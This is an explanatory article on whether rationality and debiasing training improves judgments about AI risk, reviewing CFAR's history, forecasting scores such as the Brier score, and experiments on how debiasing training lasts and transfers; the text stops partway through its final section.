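# Does rationality training improve judgment about AI risk?

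## The claim and how judgment is measured

Rationality training is instruction or practice meant to improve how people form beliefs and make decisions on any subject. Depending on the course, students learn to notice common reasoning errors, to state how sure they are as a percentage, to start an estimate from how often similar things have happened, or to look for evidence against something they already believe. Many people who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have taken such a course or use its methods. They worry most about catastrophes, up to human extinction, that AI systems might cause by escaping human control or by giving destructive power to people who misuse it. It is hard to test whether the training improves anyone's judgment about these dangers, because nobody yet knows whether the catastrophes will happen.

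### Why people worried about AI took it up

The connection owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), he argued that psychologists' experiments on human error matter to anyone assessing threats to humanity. People judge by heuristics, quick methods that usually give a good approximate answer but also produce biases, which are errors that lean the same way over many judgments. For example, most people wrongly guess that more English words start with R than have R as their third letter, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park". People might underestimate the risk of human extinction for the same reason, since they have no memory of one to draw on.

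Other biases in Yudkowsky's survey can push estimates the opposite way. In one experiment, 88 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 89% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but often more believable. This can lead people to overestimate the probability of a vividly described disaster, or of five separate safeguards all holding.

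Correcting a bias can move someone's estimate of AI risk up or down. It can also make the estimate worse, because if two biases offset each other, removing only one takes the person further from the truth.

The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes an article that gives a more practical motive. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and in 2011 a MIRI colleague, Anna Salamon, volunteered to work out how to overcome the problem. This led to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops of about four and a half days. Salamon, now CFAR's president, says about 1,900 people have attended a programme at least that long. Between 2012 and 2020, most of its donations came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because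 they thought it would help in some other way. In September 2025, after about five years of little activity, CFAR announced new workshops, and CFAR (2026) scheduled another for that autumn. Salamon says CFAR no longer plans its work backwards from the goal of recruiting people to AI safety or influencing AI policy.

LessWrong, the online forum where much of this community writes, grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. Its most common definition of rationality covers both accurate beliefs and decisions that advance one's goals. The site's maintainers say their main motive is to make powerful AI turn out well.

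Academic research on forecasting is a separate line of work. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments run by a research agency of the US intelligence community. It randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, and its results are the best-known evidence that training can improve real forecasts. On the website Metaculus, thousands of people post probabilities for future events, and AI is one of the main subjects. The site combines their answers into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

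The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), launched in 2022, studies how to forecast hard, important questions, including the future of AI. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who helped lead the Good Judgment Project. Much of its research draws on superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, where the questions were mostly geopolitical and resolved within about a year.

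### Six premises

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to rationality training and then scored their judgments about AI risk. The case for the training is therefore indirect, and it rests on six premises:

1. Training reduces errors. People who take it make fewer of the mistakes it targets than similar people who do not.
2. The gain lasts beyond the day of the course.
3. The gain transfers to unfamiliar problems, in settings where nobody prompts people to use what they learned.
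4. The gain shows up as greater accuracy in forecasts about AI that somebody can check.
5. Accuracy on those checkable forecasts is informative about who gives better probabilities of catastrophe.
6. The communities that spread the training do not cancel the gain, for instance by encouraging their members to adopt the same views.

Knowing about a bias does not guarantee the first of these. Yudkowsky's own survey describes an experiment based on a real lawsuit over a city's failure to prevent a flood. Of the participants who had only the information available to the city beforehand, 76% thought the flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. Participants in a third group knew the outcome but were explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were,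 and 56% of them found the city negligent. A warning is much less than a course, but the result is a reason to test whether debiasing (any intervention meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment) works.

Retention is the share of a training effect that remains after a delay. If trained people outscore untrained people by ten points on the day of a course and by six points two months later, retention is 60%.

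In near transfer, people apply a skill to problems like those they practised. A student who has worked through the puzzle about Linda might solve another one about a man with a different job and hobby. In far transfer, the new problem differs in content and setting, and nothing in it reminds people of the training. Some weeks later, the same student might read a ten-step scenario of how AI will develop and notice unprompted that each added step makes the whole scenario less likely. Judgments about AI risk nearly always call for far transfer, because they come up in conversations, career choices and policy meetings and seldom look like an exercise.

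The argument needs all six premises, so its overall strength is easy to overrate. Yudkowsky cites research showing that people overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all occur. If the events are independent, the correct figure is about 48%. The premises are not independent, and most can hold in part. For example, a training effect may fade by half and still be worth having. But a large effect on a test taken right after a course could shrink or disappear by the time someone estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe.

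### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Scoring a judgment requires a number. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026), an account of a conference panel, Tetlock pointed out that a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, which lets experts avoid being clearly wrong. He said good forecasting rests on calibration and resolution, also called discrimination.

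Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events an 80% chance, 80% of them happen. A 2025 guide to calibration by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to public policy, compares doctors with weather forecasters. In a study of more than 1,500 diagnoses, doctors who were 80% sure that a patient had pneumonia were right only about 20% of the time. When US weather forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained 80% of the time. The guide attributes the difference to feedback, because forecasters make thousands of predictions and often learn the answer within hours, while the doctors usually waited much longer.

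Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, and a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without it.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. For yes/no questions it is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions and pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster was completely certain of the wrong answer every time. Some tournaments, including the Good Judgment Project's, use Brier's original version, which sums the squared errors for "yes" and "no". On yes/no questions this doubles every score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.

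In this example, two forecasters predict the same ten events, five of which happen. Forecaster A says 50% every time. Each forecast misses by 0.5, so A's Brier score, the average of the squared misses, is 0.25. Forecaster B says 80% for five of the events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. Eight of B's forecasts miss by 0.2 and two miss by 0.8, so B's score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only B discriminates between events that are more likely to happen and events that are less likely.

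Forecaster C sorts the events as B does but says 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%. C is completely right eight times and completely wrong twice, for a score of 0.20, which is still better than A's despite C's overconfidence.

The Brier score splits into parts that show why:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and for these ten it is 0.25. B and C both score 0.09 for discrimination, because 80% of the events they rated as likely happened and 20% of the others did, each 0.3 away from the overall rate of 50%. C also has a calibration error of 0.04, because each of C's forecasts is 0.2 away from the true frequency in its group. Training could help C just by teaching C to be less sure. It could help A only by teaching A something about the events or a better way to use what A already knows.

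The Behavioural Insights Team argues that calibration is the result to prioritise in everyday judgment, because nearly everyone can learn it, whereas accurate forecasting also requires discrimination, which the team considers unrealistic for most people. That is sensible advice for a manager who is too sure of a hiring decision, but calibration alone is too weak a standard for a course meant to improve judgments about AI. Someone who knows only how often questions about AI resolve "yes" could give that figure as the probability for every question and be perfectly calibrated.

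Scores are also unreliable unless they cover many questions. If five independent events each have an 80% chance, exactly four will happen only about 41% of the time. Over a few questions, an honest and skilled forecaster will often look miscalibrated, and a poor one may look good. Scores depend on how hard the questions are too. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project chose which questions to answer, so the project compared each person with others on the same question.

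### What "better judgment about AI risk" could mean

Better judgment about AI risk can mean at least three things: more accurate forecasts of AI progress, more accurate probabilities of catastrophe, and better decisions. People can improve at one without improving at the others.

Forecasts of AI progress are the only ones anyone can score soon. Metaculus asked its users to predict the highest score any AI model would have on a capabilities index on August 31, 2026. That date has passed, and the question has an answer. With enough questions of this kind, a researcher could compare trained and untrained forecasters within a year or two. Other questions about AI will take much longer to score. One on the same site is about how many leading AI laboratories will mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines at the end of 2034.

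Probabilities of catastrophe are much harder to check. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 and another gives 10%. If no catastrophe happens by then, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.01. The first person has the better score, but both thought a safe outcome was likely, so it is only weak evidence about whose probability was more accurate. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. When Tetlock and colleagues launched the Forecasting Research Institute, they listed low-probability events and long-run or unobservable outcomes among the critical gaps in the science of forecasting. Superforecasters and AI specialists have given very different estimates of extinction risk, and no outcome has yet shown which group is closer.

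Better judgment does not guarantee better decisions. The Behavioural Insights Team separates a judgment, which answers "What do I think is true?", from a decision, which answers "What should I do next?". Its guide gives the example of a policymaker who weighs the evidence about a new virus calmly and without bias, makes a well-reasoned choice, and causes a disaster because the data were wrong. Outcomes alone therefore do not show whether a decision was sound, since a reckless one can also turn out well. Decisions also depend on values and other predictions. Two people may agree that an AI project carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to stop it, because they value its benefits differently or disagree about what a rival would do if it stopped. A more accurate probability would help both of them, but it would not be enough to determine what either should do.

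A change of mind about AI risk could be an improvement, but showing that it is one takes outcomes, or at least a record of better forecasts on related questions that have already resolved. Salamon recalls that some people who came to CFAR's early workshops went on to work at MIRI or to help found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large-scale risks. That is good evidence that the workshops influenced people, but not that their estimates of AI risk became more accurate, and it would not be even if every one of them had raised their estimate for reasons they could explain. Nor is it evidence of greater accuracy if a sceptic takes a forecasting course and comes out less worried. Greater worry looks like progress if we assume that people start out too dismissive of AI risk, and reassurance does if we assume that they start out too easily frightened.

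## What bias training does to test performance

Training reduces errors on tests of the biases it covers, but the average gain is small. It is less clear which kinds of training produce the gain and how strongly a better test score indicates better judgment.

### Four kinds of debiasing

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered. In the best-known demonstration, which Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe in *Anchoring effect*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune that appeared to pick a number at random. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then to estimate the percentage itself. People who saw 65 guessed 45% on average, and people who saw 10 guessed 25%.

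The same thing can happen to a manager who looks at an employee's rating from last year before giving a new one. An organisation that wanted fairer ratings could try four things:

- Tell managers about anchoring, in a lecture, a video or a warning on the form.
- Teach them a checking procedure, such as writing down two reasons why last year's rating may be wrong for this year.
- Have them rate practice cases, with feedback after each one on how far the old rating pulled them.
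- Change how the form presents the problem, by hiding last year's rating until the manager has entered a new one.

Hiding the old rating works even if the manager has never heard of anchoring, whereas the other three methods need the manager's effort. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments, of which 32 tried to change how people think, 62 changed how the decision was presented and 6 did both. None compared the two approaches directly, so it is unclear which works better. Changing the presentation has limited use for judgments about AI risk. Survey designers can hide other people's estimates until a respondent has answered, but nobody can hide the estimates in the articles and conversations where most people first hear one.

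### Why telling people is not enough

Someone who has learned about a bias still has to notice when it applies, know a better way to make the judgment, and be willing to make the effort. A lecture helps mostly with noticing, and perhaps only when the situation resembles one of the lecturer's examples.

Warnings do little against anchoring, perhaps because people can't feel how strongly an anchor has pulled them. A manager who realises that last year's rating of 90 has probably influenced her could lower her new rating, but she can't tell whether to lower it by two points or ten. Mussweiler and colleagues report that warning people about an anchor did not reduce its effect, even when the warning included the direction of the pull, and that offering a prize for the best estimate also failed. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler,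 Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier anchoring experiments with 657 people in total and found no evidence that a warning made a difference. The warning about hindsight bias in Yudkowsky's flood example was just as ineffective.

Awareness training, which tells people about a bias, may work better against some other biases. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that the training reduced people's tendency to keep believing something after learning it was made up.

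### Consider the opposite

"Consider the opposite" is the most common checking procedure in the training experiments that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed. It means looking for reasons why a first answer could be wrong before settling on it. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on the procedure, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. In both, it corrected people's judgments more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

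Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried the procedure on 60 German car mechanics and dealers at their workplaces. An experimenter posing as an ordinary customer arrived with a ten-year-old Opel and asked whether a dent was worth repairing, given what the car was worth. The conversation then went as follows:

1. The experimenter suggested a value. Half of the experts heard 5,000 marks and half heard 2,800.
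2. He asked whether that figure was too high or too low. According to the researchers' theory, an expert who wonders whether a car could be worth 5,000 marks thinks mainly of things that support the price, and those thoughts are still the easiest to recall a moment later.
3. With half of the experts in each group, he added that a friend disagreed with the figure, and asked what argued against it. An expert who had heard 5,000 might mention the 160,000 kilometres on the clock.
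4. He asked for the expert's own estimate.

The average estimates, in marks, were:

| | Heard 5,000 | Heard 2,800 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no reasons | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Gave reasons against the figure | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

Giving reasons cut the gap by two-thirds. Each of the four groups had only 15 experts, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger.

A much bigger experiment found a weaker effect. In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) gave 1,221 British public-sector managers and employees two fictional tasks, each with a high or a low starting figure. Some participants had to give two reasons why the figure was wrong. The researchers asked for only two because people who struggle to find a tenth reason may conclude that the figure was right. Giving reasons cut the gap between the high and low groups from 20 days to 14 when participants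 set a deadline for answering citizens' emails, and from about 19 points to 10 when they rated an employee out of 100. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* found that the procedure lowered inflated ratings of a supplier on cost but made no clear difference to ratings of its service.

Someone who has just read a famous researcher's 50% estimate of AI catastrophe could use the same procedure, writing down two reasons why 50% may be too high before settling on a figure. But in the car and public-sector experiments, the researchers prompted people at the right moment and told them which way to argue, so participants didn't have to notice for themselves when to use the procedure. The results are good evidence that it works when people are told to use it, but much weaker evidence that people who have learned it will use it unprompted.

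### The evidence from 54 trials

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, provide the broadest test of the first premise. They looked for every randomised trial of debiasing training in education and found 54, with 10,941 participants and 383 effect sizes (separate measurements of what training did). Their main result, which combines 160 of those effects from 41 studies, is that trained students committed fewer biases than students in a control group (pooled g = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

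Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in units of how much individual scores vary, so that researchers can combine tests with different scales:

g = J × (mean of trained group − mean of control group) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a g of 0.26 is a gain of about 4 points.

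The effect size g also gives the chance that a randomly chosen trained student outscores a randomly chosen untrained one. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, that chance is Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For g = 0.26 it is about 57%, with a confidence interval from 54% to 61%, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Training therefore helps on average, but knowing which of two students took it only slightly helps predict which will do better.

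Some biases seem easier to reduce than others. In *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland press release about the review, Swaryandini says overconfidence is relatively easy to shift because people seldom get proper feedback about it and improve when they do. The representativeness heuristic is hard to overcome, according to the review. People using it judge how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype, as most do with Linda the bank teller. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post about the project, two of the researchers write that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was "almost impossible to budge".

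In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave about 40 minutes of training to analysts who had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment, and to master's students on risk-related courses. The training was a short lecture on biases and a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both the 56 analysts and the 116 students who completed the tests showed less confirmation bias afterwards, including on questions about dangers such as floods and terrorism. The analysts' work is unusually close to judging AI risk. However, everyone took the training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice in one session. Even after the training, the analysts gave the biased answer on more than a third of the items.

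The review treats the choice of teaching method as an open question, but the researchers make stronger claims in interviews. Michael Noetel, who co-wrote the review, told EducationHQ, an education news site, that lectures were close to the worst option and video games designed to teach about biases were near the best. He credits the many judgments that players make, each with feedback, and suggests that a website where students check their own predictions could work the same way. According to the blog post, courses covering several biases worked better than courses on one. These claims are plausible, and they fit the failure of warnings against anchoring. But when methods are compared across different trials, the game trials may also have had longer courses, more motivated students or easier tests.

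The quality of the trials is a bigger worry. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws that could distort its result. Typical examples are dropouts that differ between the groups, or researchers who choose which outcomes to report after seeing the data. They also found some risk of publication bias, which occurs when trials that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't. Publication bias would make 0.26 too high. The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for these problems, so an effect below 0.14 is more likely than the interval implies.

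Swaryandini and colleagues conclude that education can reduce bias on the tasks it targets, and that more research is needed on whether this meaningfully changes real decisions. That research requires both delayed tests and field tests.

### What a bias test can and cannot show

A randomised trial with a bias test can show whether a course changed how people answer a certain kind of question. A course that doesn't change those answers is unlikely to improve harder judgments.

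However, students can pass such a test by recognising the type of question. Someone who has studied the Linda problem might learn only to pick the shorter description. That rule works on every variant of the puzzle, but it fails when the choice is between "snow tomorrow" and "snow or rain tomorrow", where the longer description is more probable. A course can raise scores by teaching either the rule or the reasoning behind it, and a test made up of Linda problems can't show which one students learned.

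Someone who shows a bias on one test may not show it on another test of the same bias. Heerma van Voss and colleagues measured confirmation bias with one set of general questions and another about national risks, and people's scores on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation is low partly because short tests are noisy. Still, a low score on a general test of confirmation bias is weak evidence that someone will avoid the bias when thinking about AI.

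Reducing bias does not always improve accuracy. An independent expert had valued the Opel at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Among the experts who heard a figure of 5,000, those who gave reasons against it valued the car at 3,130 on average, compared with 3,563 for those who did not. Giving reasons made the average slightly more accurate if the right value was 3,300 (170 marks off instead of 263), but less accurate if it was 4,500 (1,370 off instead of 937). The experiment counts as a success either way because it measured the gap between the groups that heard high and low figures, not how far their estimates were from the car's value.

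In a follow-up experiment by Mussweiler and Strack with 31 students, listing reasons moved estimates in whichever direction the reasons pointed, and by a similar amount whether the anchor was high or low. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* offers another possible explanation of how considering the opposite works, which is that people split the difference and give a more moderate answer. Moderation helps when the first answer was too extreme. But suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance, considers the opposite and moves to 10%. If the evidence supports 1%, their estimate is now worse, even though they have looked at more arguments. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that the procedure can distort an accurate judgment when someone corrects for an influence that was never there.

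Accuracy also requires knowledge of the subject. The educational psychologist John Sweller has argued that no teaching method can produce general critical thinking, and that people think critically about subjects they know well. Noetel replies that students can't learn to make sound decisions without learning how decisions go wrong. The trials partly support Noetel, since brief training does reduce some errors. But Sweller's point matters for AI risk, because a person who knows little about how companies build and test AI systems could avoid every bias covered in the training and still have no good basis for an estimate.

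## How long bias training lasts and how far it transfers

Experiments support the second premise, that the gain from training lasts, at least for training games and over two or three months. The best evidence for the third premise, that the gain transfers to unfamiliar problems, is a single field experiment with 290 students.

### Games and videos after two or three months

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a computer game with a video in two experiments. A US intelligence research agency funded the work and chose six biases that it thought affected every kind of intelligence analysis. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behavior by their character and overlooking their circumstances). The second covered anchoring, the representativeness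 heuristic and social projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does).

The researchers recruited adults in Pittsburgh and randomly assigned them to watch a 30-minute video or play a game for about an hour. Both explained the biases and suggested ways to counter them, but only the game gave people practice and feedback. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions based on little evidence. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player finds out how biased those decisions were and works through practice problems. In one type of problem, a cake turns out well after the cook uses margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. Players learn to test whether the honey made the difference by baking the cake again with sugar while keeping the margarine and brown flour.

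Participants took one bias test before the training, another straight afterwards and a third online 8 or 12 weeks later. In the first experiment 243 people completed the laboratory session and 196 the later test. In the second, 238 and 192 did. Bias scores fell by these amounts:

| | Right after | Weeks later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) | 75% |
| First video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) | 108% |
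| Second game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) | 74% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) | 75% |

Game players kept about three-quarters of their improvement. Viewers of the first video kept 108%, probably because of chance or because the people who came back for the last test differed from those who did not. The first game's effect on confirmation bias fell by nearly half in eight weeks, from 1.09 to 0.58 on the researchers' standardised scale, while its effect on the bias blind spot hardly changed.

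Being able to name a bias is a poor guide to whether someone avoids it. On a separate test of recognising biases and telling them apart, video viewers scored 69 out of 100 straight after training and game players scored 59, although the game players' own answers had become less biased. Eight weeks later, both groups had lost about half of their gains on that test, and this knowledge had faded faster than their improvement in avoiding the biases.

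The first experiment also tested near transfer by measuring confirmation bias with six kinds of problem, only three of which the game taught. Right after training, players had improved about equally on both sets. Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 on the taught kinds and 0.65 on the untaught kinds, though the two sets did not clearly differ after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. It would be strange for training to last longer on problems it didn't cover, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same kinds of problem for the third time.

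Morewedge and colleagues could not check this, because everyone in their experiments received some training. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a study that could. In it, a team led by Rhodes compared five games with a video about the same biases and with an unrelated video. People who watched the unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it, apparently because taking the tests improved their scores. The games reduced bias by more than this, so the training did have a lasting effect, but the reductions in the table are probably larger than that effect.

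Other teams retested players of similar games after eight or twelve weeks, and most found lasting reductions in bias. Clegg's team found that a game still reduced the bias blind spot after eight weeks, but Shaw's team, which used a similar game, found no reduction at all. In Rhodes's first experiment, four of the five games still worked better than the related video after eight weeks. In the second, none of the three games did after twelve. Clegg's team also had some people play twice, seven to ten days apart. The second session made no difference to confirmation bias that day, but eight weeks later, people who had played twice showed less of it than people who had played once.

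There is less evidence about ordinary teaching. Aczel's team taught 154 people about biases, either through definitions and advice or through analogies between situations where the same bias occurs. Four weeks later, neither method had a clear effect on any single bias. The analogies did improve a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring how small a sample is.

If an average course kept three-quarters of its 0.26 effect, as the games did, the effect after two or three months would be just under 0.2. A randomly chosen trained student would then outscore an untrained one about 55% of the time, compared with 57% right after the course. This estimate is probably too high, since most courses offer less practice than the games.

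### How much one review could find

Korteling and colleagues searched four databases for research on whether debiasing lasts or transfers. They screened 52 articles and kept 12, all of which retested people at least 14 days after training. Only one of the 12 tested transfer to a realistic setting. They concluded that there is "currently insufficient evidence" that such training will substantially improve decisions in real life, and they called for studies lasting at least a year.

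Korteling and colleagues counted transfer only if researchers measured what people actually did, without telling them, in a realistic setting outside the training. New test questions did not count, and neither did asking people how they would behave. The team dropped six articles because they tested only near transfer.

This standard suits the question of AI risk, where people have to use a skill unprompted. The review's "one out of 52" mainly shows that few researchers had looked for far transfer, not that they had looked and failed to find it. Of the 52 articles, 29 were not experiments on reducing cognitive bias, and the search left out research on improving reasoning more generally. Korteling and colleagues do suspect, though, that some disappointing results were never published in a journal.

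### Teaching one statistical rule

Some research outside that review is on statistics teaching. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people that a larger random sample tends to give a better estimate of the population it comes from (the law of large numbers). One group read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue, so that they could see the larger samples come closer to 70%. A second group read three worked examples about things that can be measured objectively, such as sports results. A third group had both lessons, which took about 25 minutes.

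Everyone then wrote answers to everyday problems. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. A good answer is that the old man's sample is much larger than Keith's.

Among the 347 adults and high-school students in this experiment, untrained people used statistical reasoning in 42% of their answers, people who saw only worked examples in 54%, and people who had both lessons in 64%. The examples-only group improved about as much on problems unlike the examples, which involved games of chance or matters of taste such as which college a student would like, as on problems similar to them. A second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, varied the subject of the examples. Untrained students reasoned statistically in 53% of their answers and the trained groups in 72% to 81%, and again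 the results didn't depend on whether a problem resembled the examples.

This is impressive transfer between subjects, but people took the test immediately after the lesson, which Fong and colleagues acknowledge kept the rule fresh in people's minds. The instructions also told trained groups that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. This reminder was not enough by itself, since people who got only a one-sentence definition and a brief example did no better than people who got nothing. It may still have helped those who had just learned the rule properly.

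Training also led a few people to use the rule where it didn't apply. On three problems, about 16% of trained people objected that a sample was too small when it was not, compared with about 10% of untrained people. On four similar problems, there was little sign of this.

Fong and colleagues tested people who had studied statistics in ordinary courses, so that the lesson was separate from the test. They described a businesswoman who often goes back to restaurants where her first meal was excellent and is usually disappointed, and asked why. Only 5% of students with no college statistics suggested that the first meal might not have been typical, compared with 80% of a group made up mostly of PhD-level scientists. But scientists differ from undergraduates in many ways besides their statistics courses. In another experiment, the researchers disguised the test as an opinion survey and reported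 that a statistics course can improve reasoning even then.

Fong and Nisbett continued this work in 1991 with tests after a delay, and argued that the effects of training depended little on the subject in which people learned the rule. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the improvement was statistically significant but objected that most of the college students still did not apply the training to the problems. Both can be right, because a rule can transfer to every subject even if only a minority of the people who learned it think to use it.

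More teaching may help. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett studied graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry and found that training in psychology and medicine had large effects. But even professional training can fail to carry over. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who are well calibrated about rain, were overconfident about general knowledge. In another study, doctors, like patients, changed their preferred treatment when researchers described the same results as death rates instead of survival rates.

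### An unannounced test

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that training could help much outside the classroom. In a 2018 interview, he said that people can learn to reason more carefully when something prompts them, but "the world doesn't provide cues". Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, the only study that met the review's definition of transfer.

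1. HEC Paris, a business school, offered graduate students on three programmes free training in "managerial decision-making". Students booked one session from a 20-day schedule and played the missing-neighbour game for 80 to 100 minutes.
2. In one of their regular classes, the students received a business case that was not on the syllabus. The staff who taught the class were not the ones who ran the game, and nobody mentioned a connection. By then 182 of the students had played the game and 108 had not.
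3. The case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, put each student in charge of a motor-racing team. They could race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a large but certain cost. One graph showed past engine failures at different temperatures and looked inconclusive. Only by comparing it with a second graph, of races without a failure, could students see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.
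4. Students wrote down their decision and their reasons. Two people who did not know who had played the game then counted the arguments for and against racing.

Racing was the wrong answer, and 72.2% of untrained students chose it, compared with 58.8% of trained students. Trained students also gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but they did not clearly give more arguments against it.

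Published accounts give two different percentages for this result. The original article reported that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option. The journal's current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19%, which Korteling and colleagues were already using in 2021. The lower figure is correct, because 58.8 is 19% less than 72.2. The 29% figure still appears in some places, including *Rewiring decision-making*, a 2024 summary by the researchers themselves (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti).

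The 19% is the relative fall in the share of students who raced, although Korteling and colleagues treat it as the share who showed transfer. The absolute fall was 13 percentage points, and most trained students still made the wrong choice. If the game caused the whole difference, it changed the decision of about 13 in every 100 students, but with this many students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 25.

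The game may not have caused the whole difference, because students picked their own sessions and better decision makers may tend to book early. Trained students did score slightly higher on a three-question test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer, but the game itself might have caused that. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect remained after they controlled for students' grades, test scores and work experience. They also compared only students who had played within a day before or after the case, who should have been much alike. Half of the trained students in this group chose to race, compared with 86% of the untrained. That is reassuring, but the group contained only 50 people, and the researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance.

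What the students learned is less clear, because the right answer was also the cautious one. A course that merely made people more cautious would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues considered this and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that the difference in confidence did not explain the difference in choices. This does not rule out greater caution, since someone can be confident that it is better to play safe. Trained students also paid no more attention to temperature in their written reasons than untrained students did, though temperature was what made racing a mistake. A second case, in which the evidence favoured racing, would have helped to distinguish better reasoning from greater caution. The distinction matters for AI risk because people disagree about how much caution the evidence supports.

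The experiment also did not establish how long the effect lasts. In the case, 57% of the 125 students who had played the game 11 days earlier chose to race, compared with 63% of the 57 who had played it six or seven weeks earlier. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Sellier and colleagues saw no sign that the effect had faded. But the nine-point gap between the second group and the untrained students could also be due to chance.

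Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students had learned a narrow trick, looking for evidence against a hypothesis when someone gives them one to test. Even if they are right, a trick that people remember to use in an unrelated class a week or two later is worth having. But one racing case cannot show which situations bring it to mind. In their 2024 summary, Sellier and colleagues say that the result comes from a single field experiment and needs replication in other areas.

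In a smaller, more recent study, Truong (2022) used Venn diagrams to teach people to avoid the mistake in the Linda problem, and hid the purpose of the training. People still applied what they had learned, which suggests they may not need to know what a lesson is for. This is encouraging, but the study covers one well-known puzzle, and a question about AI risk looks much less like the training than that puzzle does.

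### How judging AI risk differs

Judging AI risk differs from the tasks in these experiments in at least four ways, and the experiments cover only the first reasonably well.

- Usually nothing reminds people of the training. The racing case reproduced this, and so did the statistics test disguised as an opinion survey. The retests of the training games did not, since people who open a link to the last part of a bias experiment know what it is about.
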